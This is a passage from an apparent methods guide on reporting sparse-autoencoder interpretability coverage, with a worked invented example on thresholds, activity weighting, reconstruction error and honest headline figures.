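Readers can use the counts to calculate coverage with a different total. For example, someone who thinks dead latents shouldn't count can remove the 200 dead latents from the total and get 56.5% instead of 55.8%.

To reproduce the activations, readers need to know whether each text began with the special marker that many models expect, as well as which text collection was used. When Chen recomputed activations on Neuronpedia's passages, their median correlation with the stored values was 0.98 with the marker and 0.08 without it. When the marker was missing, the first ordinary token typically received 84% of the SAE's total activation, which would make any activity-weighted figure meaningless.

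**Scorer and distribution.** The scorer needs its own entry because changing it moved the average score for Llama neurons by 0.23. Readers need the curve because they may prefer a different threshold. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) scores every latent in two SAEs of 32,768 latents and reports a mean of 0.72, with a quarter of the latents below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.80. Raising the threshold from 0.62 to 0.80 would therefore cut coverage from 75% to 25%.

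Researchers should publish both the curve and the numbers behind it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 claims about compressed models and couldn't assess five of them. Four of the five lacked necessary information, such as a sample size or a baseline, or gave their main evidence only as a chart. A file with one row per unit, including excluded units, would avoid this problem.

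A team that sets the minimum score after seeing the scores can choose its coverage result. In the invented case, coverage is about 77% with a minimum of 0.65 and 37% with a minimum of 0.85. For this reason, *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes fields, recommends setting minimum scores in advance. Its worked example set no minimums in advance, and the paper reports this as a finding.

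In the team's second run, 244 latents passed instead of 248, so the coverage figure is stable. But 30 latents that passed the first time failed the second time, and 26 did the reverse. Even with an ICC of 0.90, one latent in seven got a different result, so a list of explained latents from one run is less reliable than the total.

The tail checks give a corrected coverage of 0.62 × 0.92 + 0.38 × 0.10, or 61% of scorable latents. This is close to the uncorrected 62% because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If 10 of the 50 high scorers had failed instead of 4, corrected coverage would be 53%.

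**Behaviour.** Barez and colleagues define behavioural coverage as the share of prompts on which changing the chosen units affects the model's performance by at least a given amount. A latent with no working description could affect every prompt, so this measures influence rather than explanation. The form therefore counts the prompts for which someone traced the answer through described units, judged by a standard set in advance. With 11 successes in 50 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%.

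The prompts should also vary in wording. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied latents in GPT-2 that respond to the name of a person receiving an object. Rewording the sentence reduced the latents' activations by only 10% to 20%, but it reduced the effect of switching them off by about half. A success rate from one sentence template may not apply to another.

### Adding activity and reconstruction

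The 62% gives every latent the same weight. To weight by activity, the team ranks the scorable latents by summed activation and divides them into quarters. Suppose the sample happens to contain 100 latents from each:

| Quarter | Latents that pass | Share of all activation | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most active | 50 of 100 | 80% | 40.0 points |
| Second | 62 of 100 | 13% | 8.1 points |
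| Third | 66 of 100 | 5% | 3.3 points |
| Least active | 70 of 100 | 2% | 1.4 points |

The contributions add up to 53%, ignoring the tiny share of activation from the rare latents. This estimate is uncertain by at least 8 points in each direction, because most of it depends on 100 latents.

A random sample can also miss the few latents that supply the most activation. Zhang and Wang found that the 30 most frequently active latents supplied 13% of the activation in the median SAE, and in some SAEs the top ten alone supplied over 30%. The team's sample has a 76% chance of including none of the top ten. If those ten supply 8% of the activation, coverage could range from 49% (all ten fail) to 57% (all ten pass). Scoring those ten as well would show where in that range coverage falls.

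Weighting can also raise coverage. *From What to How* (2025) found that in SAEs for CLIP, a model that links images with text, latents that activated more often tended to be clearer.

Reports of reconstruction error need similar detail. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) points out that a few tokens have activation vectors ten to a hundred times as long as any others. Suppose one token in 1,000 is 100 times as long as the rest, and an SAE recovers 99% of its squared length but only 80% for ordinary tokens. With ordinary tokens given a squared length of 1, the overall figure is:

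1 − (999 × 0.2 + 10,000 × 0.01) / (999 + 10,000) ≈ 97%

The error can also be concentrated in these tokens. In layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, they account for essentially all of it. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* discloses that it leaves them out. It also notes that its "explained variance" is a share of squared length, because the calculation doesn't subtract the average activation. An SAE therefore gets credit for reproducing the average, which doesn't show how tokens differ.

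A report of loss recovered should name the baseline or give the losses themselves, since Barez and colleagues allow either zeroing the activations or replacing them with their average. In an example from a commenter on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a forum thread, an SAE raises the loss from 2 to 3 and zeroing raises it to 13, so the loss recovered is 91%. If using the average raised the loss only to 5, the same SAE would recover 67%.

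### Why the shares can't be multiplied

Multiplying 56% of latents by 80% of variance gives 45%, which is not a meaningful measure of how much of the layer people understand, because the latents that pass may carry much more or much less than 56% of the reconstructed variance.

Two percentages can be multiplied to get an overall percentage only when the second is measured within the group that the first describes. Here, 90% of all latents are scorable and 62% of those pass, so about 56% of all latents pass.

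Using the activity-weighted 53% doesn't solve the problem, because variance depends on squared values. Suppose two latents are active on a token, with activations of 3 and 1 and perpendicular directions of equal length, and only the stronger one has a good description. It supplies 75% of the activation but 90% of the reconstruction's squared length. If the reconstruction has 80% of the token's squared length and the error is perpendicular to it, the described latent accounts for 72% of the total, whereas multiplying 75% by 80% gives 60%. With many latents in overlapping directions, the product could be too low or too high.

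Researchers can measure the combined share by rebuilding the activations from only the explained latents. In *From Correlation to Cause*, the interpreted latents accounted for only about a third of the variance, although the full SAE reproduced nearly all of it. Before doing this, the invented team would have to score many more latents, starting with the most active.

Even the direct measure overstates coverage, because it uses the latents' true activations. When a latent just reaches the team's threshold of 0.75, a scorer using its description misjudges a quarter of the test passages. The measure also covers only one layer. The 22% success rate on prompts can't be combined with any of these figures, since a traced answer may depend on only a few dozen latents across many layers.

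### The same data in two headlines

The invented results could easily appear under the headline "Researchers can now explain 62% of an AI model". That would turn a share of the scorable latents in one layer into a share of the whole model. A fair version would be longer:

"Short descriptions passed a preset test for about 62% of the testable latents in one layer of a language model, or 56% if untestable ones count as failures. The latents leave out 20% of the variation in that layer. Researchers could trace the model's answer on 11 of 50 random prompts."

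Some published descriptions of coverage are misleading. Bronsdon writes in *A Review of Towards Monosemanticity* that "sparse autoencoders make AI 70% interpretable". The article explains that the 70% is the share of nearly 15,000 latents that human raters matched to a single concept. It also says the study used layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, but Bricken and colleagues describe splitting a layer of 512 neurons in a small model into more than 4,000 latents.

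Researchers can make such mistakes less likely by stating which interpretations their results don't support. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a general template for reporting AI evaluations, includes guidance on valid and invalid interpretations. For the invented case, one sentence would be enough: "These figures do not estimate what share of the model people understand."

### One number or several

A single number is easy to compare, fits in a table, and lets a team track its progress. It is also harder to manipulate if everyone agrees on it in advance, because a team that reports ten measures can draw attention to whichever one improved.

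A single score can be high even when a method explains little about the model. *SAEBench* gives the example of an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per token, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still give no insight into the model. Averaging several measures can also hide a failure. The worked example in *MERCI Cards* has an average score of 0.92, but two of its dimensions would fail a minimum of 0.80.

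An average also depends on its weights, especially when the measures disagree. Chanin compared how SAEBench's measures rank SAEs. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 for four very different SAEs but only 0.08 for four similar ones, so changing the weights could easily change which one scores highest. Adding more measures doesn't necessarily help, because only seven of the 34 that Chanin examined could distinguish the similar SAEs with confidence.

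Barez and colleagues want researchers to report on five dimensions: whether the method attributes the behaviour to the right components, how much of the behaviour those components account for, whether the findings are stable, whether the components cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanations. They acknowledge that this may require too many resources for large studies and that the thresholds for success are somewhat arbitrary. Much of the coverage form takes less work, because the lines on exclusions, text, models and the distribution need no extra experiments.

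A reasonable compromise is to choose one main figure in advance and always print a few others beside it. A good main figure is the share of all units that pass, counting excluded units as unexplained, because a team can't raise it by excluding more units. In the invented case, this share is 56%. A team could still raise it by training a smaller dictionary of easily described latents, but that would probably increase the reconstruction error, so the team should print the 20% of missing variance beside it.
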